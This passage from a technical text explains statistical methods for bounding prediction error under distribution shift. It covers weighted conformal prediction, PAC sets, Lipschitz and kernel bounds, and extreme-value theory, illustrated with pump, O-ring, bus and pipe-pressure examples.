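Without a shift, w would be 1. In Kouw and Loog's example, the variance is finite. It would be infinite if the old standard deviation were less than about 0.71 times the new one, even though the two regions would still overlap everywhere and the score would still be unbiased.

### Effective sample size and the number of variables

As a formula, the effective sample size is

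n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 200 pump records, 190 of them at low speed with weight 0.53 and ten at full speed with weight 10, it is 38.

Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that n_eff/n approaches 1/E_new[w(x)] as n grows. For d independent normal variables whose means all shift by λ standard deviations, they find that this limit is exp(−dλ²). With a shift of half a standard deviation, 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 779 for one variable, 287 for five, 82 for ten and 7 for twenty. A change that is barely visible in any single sensor can therefore make old data almost useless when many sensors change together.

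They also prove that adding a variable can never raise this limiting fraction, even if the variable has no effect on the outcome. In one of their simulations, the outcome depends only on the first variable, yet weighted decision trees predict worse as irrelevant variables are added. On ten real datasets, mostly padded with random noise variables, they found that selecting relevant variables before weighting gave lower errors than weighting with all of them. Selecting variables first often outperformed even exact weights. They kept only the simulations in which the shift did the most harm, so the improvement is probably smaller in ordinary cases.

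Dropping variables has its own risk. If an analyst dropped leak-check pressure from the O-ring data, and pressure both affected damage and changed between the old and new flights, the relation between temperature and damage would appear to change, and the first condition of the identity would fail. Variables are safe to drop when engineers have reason to believe they don't affect the outcome.

Another approach relies on the fitted model instead of weights. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (Xu and Tibshirani, 2022) uses the fitted model to generate artificial outcomes for both the old and new inputs, refits the predictor to the artificial old data, and measures its error on the artificial new data. In a simulation with 100 observations and 50 variables, this method estimated prediction error more accurately than ordinary cross-validation when the new inputs were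 more spread out. But because the artificial outcomes come from the fitted model, the method mostly measures how noise in the data affects the predictions and cannot detect that the model has the wrong shape in the new region.

### Conformal prediction with weights

Split conformal prediction gives an operator an interval around each new prediction, whereas an average error doesn't show how wrong the next prediction might be. The analyst fits the predictor to one part of the labelled data and computes its absolute errors on the other n points, which form the calibration set. The 95% interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus q, where q is the k-th smallest calibration error and k is 0.95·(n + 1) rounded up.

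If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is among the k smallest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 0.95. If k = n + 1, no calibration error is large enough to guarantee 95%, and the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 calibration points, for the same reason that a 95% bound on the error in a new regime needs at least 19 regimes.

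Under covariate shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely. If we saw all n + 1 points without knowing which one is new, point i would be the new one with probability proportional to w(xᵢ), because full-speed records, for example, are more likely to come from next year than from this year. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) therefore gives each calibration error the weight w(xᵢ) and the new point the weight w(x). It sets q to the smallest error for which the calibration points with errors up to q carry at least 95% of the total weight, where the total includes the new point's weight. If the density ratio is known, the resulting intervals cover at least 95% of outcomes on average in the new region.

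Suppose the plant calibrates on the 200 pump records, and every full-speed error is larger than every low-speed one. Without weights, k is 0.95 × 201 rounded up, or 191, so q is the smallest of the ten full-speed errors. The resulting interval covers nearly all outcomes at low speed but only about one in eleven at full speed. Its average coverage is about 95% on the old mix and 55% on the new one. With weights, a new full-speed point brings the total weight to 210, and 95% of that is 199.5. The calibration weights add up to 200, but only 190 without the largest error, so q has to be the largest error. For a new low-speed point, q is also the largest error. Coverage at full speed rises to 10/11, or 91%, and average coverage on the new mix is about 95%.

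A new point gets a finite 95% interval only if its weight is at most 1/19 of the total calibration weight. Otherwise, its interval is infinite. With 50 calibration points of weight 1, the limit is 50/19, or about 2.63. The pump's calibration points have a total weight of 200, so the limit is about 10.5, just above the full-speed weight of 10. If the pump spent 60% of next year at full speed instead of 50%, that weight would be 12 and every interval at full speed would be infinite.

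The O-ring record is too small for this method, even with all 23 flights used for calibration. If half of next season's launches took place at 63°F or below, each of those launches would have a weight of 2.9, above the limit of 23/19 = 1.2. Their intervals would all be infinite, even though four earlier flights launched at such temperatures.

### How often the weighted method abstained

In their engineering benchmark, Lawal and colleagues ran the weighted method with density ratios from a classifier. The table gives its results under mild and hard shift. Coverage counts only the points for which the method gave a finite interval.

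| Dataset | Mild shift: n_eff | Abstained | Coverage | Hard shift: n_eff | Abstained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 0.95 | 60 | 97% | 0.67 |
| Energy | 12 | 54% | 0.94 | 47 | 100% | none |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 0.97 | 46 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 0.90 | 10 | 100% | none |
| Naval | 130 | 0% | 0.94 | 86 | 100% | none |
| Aircraft engines | 203 | 1% | 0.96 | 367 | 37% | 0.97 |
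| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 0.97 | 33 | 68% | 0.95 |

Under mild shift, on the four datasets with an effective sample size above 120, the method gave an interval for almost every point, with coverage of at least 0.94. On the six datasets with a comparable shift, its coverage was 0.95 on average and 0.92 in the worst subgroup, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 for the same intervals without weights. Part of this improvement may come from abstaining on difficult points, because the unweighted method had to give an interval for every point.

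Better density estimates would not have reduced the abstentions, which came from having too few relevant calibration points. The researchers had created the mild shift on those six datasets with a known formula, so they could repeat the calibration with exact weights. The method then abstained on 28% of points, compared with 26% when the weights were estimated, and its coverage was almost the same.

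Under hard shift, the method abstained on an average of 85% of points across the seven datasets. In five of them, the new inputs lay beyond the data, where the density ratio is infinite, so abstaining was correct and the method would have abstained on every point if its weights had been exact. It gave a few finite intervals because a classifier wrongly assigned some points moderate weights. On Concrete, these intervals missed a third of the outcomes. An operator could not have told that they were less reliable than usual.

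The table also shows a limitation of the effective sample size. On Concrete it rose from 38 under mild shift to 60 under hard shift, while abstention rose from 26% to 97%. The formula uses only the weights of old inputs. If the new inputs lie entirely outside the tested region, the old inputs can all have similar, small weights, which keeps the effective sample size high. The analyst should therefore also compare each new point's weight with the total calibration weight.

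### Coverage for one particular calibration set

The conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but a plant has only one. With 19 calibration points and no shift, q is the largest error. The interval's true coverage is below 95% if all 19 errors fall in the lower 95% of the error distribution, which has probability 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 38%. By the same calculation, the probability that coverage is below 90% is 14%. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting makes the true coverage even more variable because it reduces the effective sample size.

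A stronger guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC), limits this variation. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, a PAC prediction set misses at most a share ε of new outcomes. If ε and δ are both 5% and q is the largest calibration error, this guarantee requires 59 calibration points instead of 19, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park et al., 2021) obtains such sets by rejection sampling. The analyst keeps each calibration point with probability w(xᵢ)/B, where B is an upper bound on the weights. The remaining points are distributed like new ones, so the analyst can choose the width with the Clopper–Pearson limit, an exact binomial bound on the share of misses. For the pump, B is 10, so the analyst keeps all ten full-speed records and about ten of the 190 low-speed ones. With 20 points and no misses, the 95%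 upper limit on the miss rate is 14%. To get 59 points after rejection, the plant would need about 590 records.

Park and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the weights. Their method, as described in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), takes an interval for each weight and chooses a width that is valid for every combination of weights within those intervals. The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true weights. Their procedure needs a setting, E, and they leave estimating it rigorously to future work.

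Other work still assumes known weights and studies how much data the guarantee needs. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) derives bounds of this type for several conformal methods. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 on a small part of the input space and 0.99 elsewhere. A bound that depends on the largest ratio effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21. But only about 1% of new inputs fall in the small part, and the effective sample size is still about 83% of the actual size. The same paper shows that weighted conformal prediction becomes a PAC method if the analyst raises its target coverage by a calculated amount. In its comparison with rejection sampling, which method gives the narrower interval depends on the problem.

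### Guarantees for shifts of bounded size

If the density ratio is unknown, the analyst can instead assume that the shift is not too large. Total variation distance measures the shift as the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, use this distance to bound the loss of coverage. The analyst chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration point before seeing the data, for example a smaller weight for older records. The weights no longer have to be density ratios. In the form given in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023), the bound for a 95% interval is

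coverage ≥ 0.95 − Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of point i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data sequence changes when the new point and point i swap places. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the weights do not weaken the guarantee.

Suppose a sensor has drifted, and dᵢ is 0.2 for the 50 oldest calibration records and 0.02 for the 50 most recent. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most (50 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.02)/101 = 0.11, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 84%. Giving the old records a weight of 0.1 raises it to 91%, and dropping them raises it to 93%. However, using fewer records makes the realised coverage more variable, so dropping the old ones is not always best. If the new inputs lie entirely outside the tested region, every dᵢ is 1 and the bound no longer guarantees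 any coverage.

Robust conformal prediction instead fixes the coverage and widens the interval. The analyst chooses a distance r and makes the interval wide enough to give 95% coverage for every error distribution within r of the old one. If the distance is total variation, a shift within that distance changes the coverage of a fixed interval by at most r. For r = 0.03, the analyst can therefore calibrate at 98% instead of 95%, which takes at least 49 calibration points. For r = 0.05 or more, only an infinite interval guarantees 95% coverage.

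Other distances suit other kinds of change, and *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Cauchois and colleagues use f-divergences, a family of distances based on ratios of probabilities, and find the worst case in the ball by optimisation. Aolaritei and colleagues use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows all errors to grow by a small amount and a small share of them to change arbitrarily. If the pump's errors may all grow by up to 1°C and 2% of them may change arbitrarily, the analyst takes the half-width for 97% coverage and adds 1°C.

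Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the ball small by using an observable feature of the new conditions. Their robot must avoid moving obstacles whose behaviour varies with factors such as traffic density. They train a generative model on data from varied conditions, observe the current density, and generate artificial calibration data for it. They then use a robust interval to cover the remaining difference between the artificial and real data. In simulation, this method kept the robot safe across several shifts, while a planner calibrated on one fixed set of conditions had more safety violations. The guarantee still requires a bound on the generative model's error.

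### Who chooses the radius

The analyst chooses the radius r but cannot use labelled data from the tested region to confirm that it is large enough. The two-function argument applies again, because the same data could precede a small shift or a large one.

Unlabelled inputs from the new region can sometimes show that a radius is too small. If a classifier distinguishes old inputs from new ones with 90% accuracy on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between the two input distributions is at least about 0.8. The distance between the full distributions, which include outcomes, is at least as large, so a smaller radius for them would be wrong. But poor classification does not show that the radius is large enough, because the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed. If the ball is around the distribution of errors, inputs alone cannot show whether the radius is large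 enough or too small, since very different inputs can have similar errors.

The best basis for choosing a radius is usually a physical limit or a record of earlier shifts. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, consider image classifiers whose inputs change with sensing conditions. They assume that the share of each class stays the same and that images of each class move by at most a distance ρ, which they treat as known in advance because physical limits constrain such changes. The guaranteed coverage falls as ρ grows and as the classifier becomes more sensitive to small changes in its input.

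Their method calibrates on unlabelled images from the new conditions, using the classifier's own predictions as labels and replacing some uncertain ones with random labels. In tests on handwritten digits with a coverage target of 80%, ordinary calibration on old images covered 72%, 37% and 24% as the distortion increased. The new method covered more at each level, with 90%, 76% and 53%, but missed the target at the two stronger ones. These misses are consistent with the theory, whose guarantee weakens as the shift grows, but a reader who saw only the 80% target would expect too much coverage under stronger distortion.

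An analyst who reports a robust interval should therefore state the value of r, the distance it is measured in, and the reason for choosing that value. Reporting the interval's width for several values of r also helps, because it shows how large the shift could be before the decision would change.

### Why weights do not correct a changed relation

The haulage firm's lorries run at the same speeds and loads after the workshop switches to cheaper brake pads, so every density ratio is 1, the effective sample size equals n, and weighted conformal prediction returns the same intervals as before. Suppose those intervals were the prediction plus or minus 3 metres and covered 95% of stops, with normally distributed errors. If the new pads add 5 metres to every stop, coverage falls to about 10%.

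The error distribution has then moved by a total variation distance of at least 0.85, so a total variation ball that included the change would give only infinite intervals. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball that let every error grow by 5 metres would give a usable interval of plus or minus 8 metres. But to choose that ball, the firm would already have to know roughly how much worse the new pads were, which would require braking tests or knowledge of the pads.

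In the benchmark, the weighted method still had good coverage on the aircraft-engine and air-quality data, where the relation between inputs and output had changed. Lawal and colleagues point out that nothing guaranteed this. The weights depended only on the inputs, so they would have been the same even if the new engine fault had changed the remaining life much more.

### Average coverage and coverage at each input

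Even with exact weights and an unchanged relation, the guarantee holds only on average over the new region. In the pump example, coverage is 91% at full speed, where an overheated bearing may matter most. If next year's mix differs from the one the analyst assumed, the average coverage will differ too.

No method can guarantee 95% coverage at every value of a continuous input with finite intervals unless it assumes something about how the outcome depends on the input. An exact temperature almost never recurs in the data, and the outcomes in a narrow enough band around it could be anything without affecting any calibration point. The argument with two functions therefore also applies inside the tested region, at every value missing from the data. Ruling out such bands requires a further assumption, such as smoothness.

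A separate coverage guarantee is possible for each of a few groups. The plant can calibrate separately at low and full speed, and it then needs no weights if conditions within each speed stay the same. Each speed needs at least 19 calibration points of its own for a finite 95% interval. The plant has only ten at full speed, so it must measure at least nine more or accept an interval with 91% guaranteed coverage there.

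## Guarantees beyond the data from assumptions about the function

The plant can collect more full-speed records because its pump already runs at full speed. The bus company has no trips below −5°C, so it has nothing to reweight. A guarantee for those temperatures has to rule out functions that agree with every old trip but follow a different pattern below −5°C, and only an assumption about the function can do that. The following assumptions are ordered roughly from weak to strong. Stronger ones usually give narrower bounds but are harder to defend with evidence from outside the data.

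### Relations that only rise or only fall

Lavine assumed that O-ring damage never becomes less likely as the temperature drops. Under this assumption, the probability p of damage to a joint is at least as high at 31°F as on any past flight, so an analyst can pool the four coldest flights, which had five damaged joints out of 24. If p at 31°F were below 0.086, the chance of five or more damaged joints on those flights would have been under 5%, so 0.086 is a 95% lower confidence limit for p. (The 53°F flight alone gives a limit of 0.06.) If damage to each of the six joints is independent, this limit implies at least a 42% chance that a launch at 31°F would damage one or more of them. The analyst should choose which flights to pool without looking at the damage, because picking the worst group would make the limit too high.

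The upper limit on p at 31°F remains 1, so the assumption can justify refusing a launch but not approving one. At 90°F, which is above the tested range, damage would be no more likely than at 81°F, so the assumption could support a launch but not rule one out.

Thiokol's bench tests, in which colder rubber recovered more slowly, are independent evidence for this assumption. The three test firings at 40 to 49°F that caused no damage are some evidence against it, unless test-stand results don't carry over to flight. Refusing the launch because of a false assumption would have delayed NASA, but approving a launch because of one could kill a crew. Many relations also reverse direction. An electric bus, for example, loses range in cold weather because of its heater and in hot weather because of its air conditioning.

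### A limit on the slope

For a two-sided bound, the analyst can assume that the outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let f be the true relation between input and outcome, and d(x, x′) the distance between two inputs. A function has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every x and x′

Suppose someone measures y at input x₀ with an error of at most E. Then f(x₀) is at most y + E, and

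f(x) ≤ f(x₀) + L·d(x, x₀) ≤ y + E + L·d(x, x₀)

If a measured value is 80, with an error of at most 2, and the slope is at most 50 per unit, then the outcome at a distance of 0.3 from the measured point is at most 80 + 2 + 50 × 0.3 = 97. This is below the safety limit of 100, so the analyst can certify that input. If the slope can be as high as 70, the bound is 103 and the analyst cannot certify the input, although the true value may well be below 100. The certified region extends to a distance of 0.36 with a slope limit of 50, and 0.26 with a limit of 70.

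Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, prove the corresponding lower bound, for a quantity that must stay above a limit. If the assumptions are true, the bound holds with certainty, not just with high probability. They also allow the noise limit to vary between inputs and L·d to be any continuous, increasing function of distance that starts at zero.

The noise limit E matters more when there are many measurements. Each measurement gives its own upper bound, and the analyst will use the lowest, which tends to come from a measurement that noise made too low. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so E has to be set for a chosen confidence level. With 100 measurements, E has to be about 3.3 standard deviations for 95% confidence that none of the upper bounds is too low.

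The slope limit is harder to obtain. In noise-free data, the slope between two points, |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)| divided by their distance, cannot exceed L, so the steepest observed slope is a lower bound on L. The function may be steeper between measured points or beyond them. Suppose air drag grows with the square of speed and equals 400 newtons at 20 metres per second, the fastest tested speed. The steepest slope anywhere in the tested region is 40 newtons per metre per second. Using that slope as L gives an upper bound of 800 newtons at 30 metres per second, but the actual drag there is 900 newtons.

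Noise makes observed slopes even less useful. If two readings are taken at inputs 0.1 apart and each has an error of up to 2, the slope between them can be wrong by up to 40 in either direction. Statisticians have methods for estimating L, but Fiedler and colleagues object that these methods need measurements at inputs already known to be safe.

Outside evidence for L can come from conservation laws or a component's published sensitivity. For example, the heat from friction in a pump bearing cannot exceed the power the motor supplies. The assumption fails if the outcome jumps, as when a relief valve opens or an oil film breaks down. The calculated bound does not reveal this failure, because the calculation takes L as given.

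### Keeping every function that fits

With several measurements, the bounds on f(x) are

upper(x) = the smallest of yᵢ + E + L·d(x, xᵢ)

lower(x) = the largest of yᵢ − E − L·d(x, xᵢ)

Suppose the example with L = 50 also includes a reading of 68, taken 0.2 further back. This reading limits the outcome at the new input to at most 68 + 2 + 50 × 0.5 = 95, which is tighter than the limit of 97 from the nearer reading.

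Control engineers call this a set-membership method. It keeps every function that satisfies the slope limit and agrees with the data to within E, rather than selecting a single best-fitting curve. Fiedler and colleagues credit Milanese and Novara (2004) with introducing it explicitly for modelling dynamic systems from data, although similar methods existed earlier. Narrowing the interval requires a further assumption, because upper(x) and lower(x) both have slopes of at most L and agree with every measurement to within E, so either could be the true function.

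Data can show that a slope limit L is too low, but can't confirm that it is high enough everywhere. If two outcomes at inputs a distance d apart differ by more than 2E + L·d, no function with that slope limit passes within E of both. For example, with E = 2, readings of 80 and 92 at inputs 0.1 apart rule out L = 50, because their difference of 12 exceeds 4 + 5 = 9. The smallest L consistent with these two readings is 80. If no pair of outcomes violates the limit, L is high enough for the measured points but may be too low elsewhere.

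### Average error after a small shift

A slope limit also bounds the average error after the inputs shift. The Wasserstein distance W₁ is the smallest average distance the old inputs must move to match the new distribution. If every bus trip is 1°C colder than before, W₁ is 1°C. W₁ still reflects the size of the shift when the old and new regions do not overlap, whereas the density ratio becomes infinite and the total variation distance reaches its maximum.

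Let L_true be the steepest slope of the true relation and L_pred that of the predictor. The gap between the two functions changes by at most L_true + L_pred per unit of distance, so

average error in the new region ≤ average error in the old region + (L_true + L_pred)·W₁

Suppose the bus's true range changes by at most 4 km per degree and the predicted range by at most 3 km. If all trips are one degree colder, the average error grows by at most 7 km. If they are 20 degrees colder, the bound allows the average error to grow by 140 km, which makes the bound useless for a bus with a range of 200 km.

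*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that needs only the predictor's slope, which software can bound from a neural network's parameters. This would avoid the need to know the true function's slope, but the proof has a gap because it keeps the distribution of outcomes fixed while the input moves. For example, a predictor that always returns zero has a slope of zero, so the paper's formula implies that its error cannot grow, however much the true outcome changes.

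In the correct bound, with both slopes, the added term does not shrink as the analyst collects more data from the old region. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, also point out that it grows with the number of variables. If each of d variables ranges over 0 to 1 in the old data and 0 to 1 + δ in the new, the distance is proportional to δ√d. Additive Wasserstein bounds are therefore useful only for small shifts, and even then they limit the average error rather than the error at any particular input.

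### Kernel and Gaussian process bounds

The kernel k(x, x′) of a Gaussian process also defines a family of functions, built from weighted sums of kernels centred at different inputs. Each function in the family has a norm ‖f‖, which is large if the function takes large values or fluctuates rapidly. An analyst who can put an upper limit on the norm of the function being learned gets an error bound at every input, often a narrower one than a slope limit gives.

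Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, state the bound for noise-free data. (RKHS stands for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that belongs to a kernel.) Let s be the function of smallest norm that passes through all the data. Then

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²)

P is the power function, the square root of the Gaussian process variance v(x) with the noise set to zero. It is zero at the measured inputs and grows away from them. The proof of the bound splits the kernel centred at x into a linear combination of the kernels centred at the measured inputs and a remainder of norm P(x). Since f and s have the same inner product with the first part, only the remainder contributes to the error |f(x) − s(x)|, which is therefore at most P(x)·‖f − s‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Finally, ‖f − s‖² equals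 ‖f‖² − ‖s‖² because s is an orthogonal projection of f.

Suppose an analyst has one exact measurement, a value of 8 at 53°F, and wants a prediction for 31°F. The kernel is again exp(−r²/2ℓ²), and B is the assumed upper limit on ‖f‖.

| Length ℓ | Norm limit B | Prediction at 31°F | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50°F | 10 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| 50°F | 20 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 10°F | 10 | 0.7 | 6.0 |

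Doubling B triples the possible error. Shortening ℓ moves the prediction almost to zero. The choice of kernel similarly changed how the Gaussian processes behaved in the engineering benchmark. The single measurement is not enough to determine B or ℓ.

*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) extends the guarantee to noisy data. If the true function's norm is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ the function lies within B·σ(x) + η(x) of the Gaussian process's prediction at every x, where σ(x) is the process's standard deviation and η(x) is a noise term that the analyst can compute. This bound holds for a fixed, unknown function, whereas an ordinary 95% Gaussian process interval is calculated by treating the function as a random draw from the model.

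Earlier bounds of this kind were so wide and hard to compute that engineers replaced the required multiplier of σ(x) with a guess. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues list published systems that used 2, 3 or 4. They tested a multiplier of 2 on 100 random functions whose norm was known to be 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets with inputs between 0 and 1 and checked the interval from −2 to 2. On average, the true function left the interval somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

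They then ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries new inputs only where such an interval indicates safety, 10,000 times on one function.

| How they set the interval | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Multiplier guessed as 2 | 2,862 |
| Rigorous formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 (too small) | 1,338 |
| Rigorous formula, true norm | 0 |

The rigorous formula allowed for failure in at most 1% of runs, but 13% failed when the norm, its main input, was wrong. The theorem was correct, but it gave little protection because the norm had been guessed.

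The analyst also cannot determine the norm of f from the data. Because s has the smallest norm of all functions through the data, ‖s‖ is only a lower bound on ‖f‖, just as observed slopes are only a lower bound on L. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that gives an upper bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) still describes deriving such a bound as currently impossible. Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because the intervals become too wide to use and engineers have no intuition for what counts as large.

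For the kernel in the example, a norm of at most B implies a slope of at most B/ℓ, which is 0.2 per degree when B = 10 and ℓ = 50°F. An engineer who knows that the quantity can change faster than this can reject B. However, a plausible slope does not confirm B. The function |x|, for example, has a slope of at most 1, but its corner gives it an infinite norm under many smooth kernels, so no finite B would be correct.

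Several groups try to estimate the norm instead. *PACSBO* (2024) trains a neural network on artificial functions with known norms and uses it to predict the norm of the real function. This works only if the real function resembles the artificial ones. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) derives a safety guarantee from a statistical overestimate of the norm. According to the same paper, estimating a Lipschitz constant is similarly difficult.

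Wenzel and colleagues estimate ‖f‖ in a more principled way. As the measured points become denser, ‖s‖ rises towards ‖f‖ at a rate that depends on the smoothness of f, so they fit a curve to this rise and extrapolate to its limit. Their estimates were very accurate on test functions. In their table, the upper estimate is below the true norm for one function, a sine wave (4.49873 against 4.49880), although they write that this never happened where the true norm was known. The difference is negligible in practice, but it confirms their caution that the method is partly heuristic for finitely many points.

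The method needs dense, noise-free values over the whole region of interest, so the bus company cannot apply it to its trip data. The company could instead apply it to a detailed simulation of the battery that runs at any temperature. The norm limit would be as trustworthy as the simulation, and the company could defend the limit by comparing the simulation with cold-weather tests on similar batteries.

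### Analytic functions and noise

An analytic function equals a convergent power series around every point of its domain. Its exact values on a short interval determine it everywhere it can be continued analytically. If f is analytic, a function g that matches f up to the edge of the data and then differs cannot be analytic. Assuming analyticity therefore removes the ambiguity in the two-functions argument completely, but only if there are infinitely many exact measurements.

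Noise brings much of the ambiguity back. Let the data cover the interval from −1 to 1, and define

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

A polynomial of degree n that stays small on the interval can be larger by a factor of roughly ζ(ω)ⁿ at a point ω outside it. For example, the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 never exceeds 1 in size between −1 and 1, but equals 7,563 at 1.5. Adding 0.01 times this polynomial to a fitted curve would be undetectable in data with errors of 0.01, but would change the prediction at 1.5 by 76.

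A lower-degree polynomial amplifies noise less but fits the function less well. The best degree depends on how far the function can be continued before it reaches a singularity, a point where it stops being analytic. For the function 1/(x + 3), which has a singularity at −3, and measurement errors of 0.01, balancing the two effects gives an error of about 0.12 at a distance of 1.5 from the centre and about 0.9 at 2.9, ignoring constant factors. Analyticity makes extrapolation possible, but the error grows quickly with distance.

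Adcock and colleagues studied how this changes with many variables, even infinitely many. They rescale each variable so that the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and let variable i range from −ωᵢ to ωᵢ in the new region. A number bᵢ describes how rough the function may be in variable i, with small values for smooth variables, and ε is a smoothness budget shared by all the variables. For some p between 0 and 1, let rᵢ = ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p − 1). The extrapolation condition is

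Σ bᵢ·(rᵢ − 1) < ε

and the products bᵢ·rᵢ must also decay fast enough, in essence so that the sum of their p-th powers is finite. Then, with high probability, a suitable polynomial fitted to m noise-free points has an error of at most

C·(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

at every point of the new region. For p = 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/m, apart from the logarithm. A smaller p gives a faster rate but increases every rᵢ, so the permitted region is smaller. Unlike the Wasserstein bound, this one goes to zero as the old data accumulate, even if the new inputs are all outside the tested region.

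Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one dimension, errors fall exponentially with the polynomial's degree. But to keep noise amplification as low as in the theorem, the degree can grow only like the logarithm of m, so the error outside the data falls only as a power of m. With very many variables, the error inside the data already falls only as a power of m, and extending every variable's range by the same permitted factor leaves that power unchanged, though it can increase C.

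The permitted factor can be small. One of their test functions has 32 variables, and its nearest singularity is at −3. Their condition guarantees a rate of 1/m only up to ω = 1.036, less than 4% beyond the data, and the guaranteed rate falls to zero at ω = 1.343. In experiments with a more practical polynomial method, errors still fell steadily at ω = 1.6 and 1.8. The condition is therefore too cautious for this function, but good results on one function don't extend the guarantee to others.

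They also trained ordinary neural networks on standard engineering formulas. For a formula describing an electrical circuit, the error fell as m to the power −0.4 inside the training range, where m is the amount of training data, and as m to the power −0.19 when every range was 30% wider. Halving the error would take about 6 times as much data inside the training range and 38 times as much in the wider region. For a piston formula, the exponent changed from −0.44 to −0.21 when the ranges were 40% wider. They also trained networks on smooth inputs to solve equations for flow through porous ground and for a swirling fluid. The errors on rougher inputs fell with more data, though slowly in some cases.

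Errors in real measurements would make the guarantee weaker than these formulas give. If each outcome has an error of up to χ, the theorem's noise term grows with m, so beyond some point extra data loosen the error bound. For p = 1/2, with m chosen to minimise the bound, the bound is proportional to χ^(2/3). Ignoring the constant, measurement errors of up to 0.001 would then give a prediction error bound of 0.01.

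The theorem gives a rate but no numerical value for C, so it cannot certify a particular machine. The polynomial fit in the proof is also impractical to compute because it requires comparing an enormous number of possible models, and the analyst must know the limits ωᵢ of the new region in advance. Knowing the governing equations would be the best evidence for the smoothness assumption, since solutions of many equations for heat and diffusion depend analytically on their parameters. But the assumption can fail outside the data. The flow of water through a pipe may vary smoothly with temperature from 60°C down to 5°C and then stop when the water freezes, while an analytic curve fitted to the warmer data would still predict flow at −5°C.

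### Extreme-value theory

Extreme-value theory makes assumptions about the tail of a distribution instead of the shape of a function. It suits a question such as how high the pressure in a pipe might go on the worst day in 10,000, when the plant has records for only 1,000 days. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain the main result. For most common distributions, the amounts by which a quantity X exceeds a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

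P(X ≤ x | X > u) ≈ 1 − (1 + γ·(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape γ determines how heavy the tail is. If γ is negative, the quantity has a maximum. If a share q of all days exceeds u, the level that a smaller share t exceeds is approximately

u + (σ/γ)·((q/t)^γ − 1)

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily peaks exceed 80 bar, and σ is 5 bar. Then q = 0.05, t = 0.0001 and q/t = 500.

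| Shape γ | Level exceeded on one day in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 98 bar |
| 0 (limiting case) | 111 bar |
| 0.2 | 142 bar |

A pipe rated for 120 bar is strong enough in the first two cases but not in the third. Only the 50 days above the threshold provide information about γ, so the standard error of its estimate is about 0.14, which is too large to tell these cases apart reliably. A lower threshold would provide more days but make the approximation worse.

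An extreme-value calculation assumes that the process stays the same and that the record is too short to include its most extreme values. If a plant raises its operating pressure, the process changes, and the tail estimated from the old record no longer applies. Extreme-value theory could estimate how often a January morning at Cape Canaveral falls below 31°F, but not how an O-ring performs at that temperature.

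Leroux, Dombry and Sabourin (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs*, add the assumption that the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable for very large inputs. They require these inputs to follow a heavy-tailed distribution and the outcome's quantiles to converge as the inputs grow, so that far from the centre the quantiles depend only on the direction of the input vector. In a river network, the direction would be the proportions between flows at different upstream gauges. The method learns from the directions of the largest recorded inputs and applies the result to still larger ones. Its guarantee covers the average error over extreme inputs in the limit, not the error at any one of them.

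This assumption is strong for a machine with a single severe variable. A positive number has only one direction, so the method would predict the same quantile for every extreme value. If damage keeps rising with speed, that prediction will be too low, as the tree-based predictions of heating load were. Long records from similar sites or machines could show whether outcomes level off and whether the same mechanism produces moderate and severe events. For example, a river may behave quite differently once it overtops its banks.

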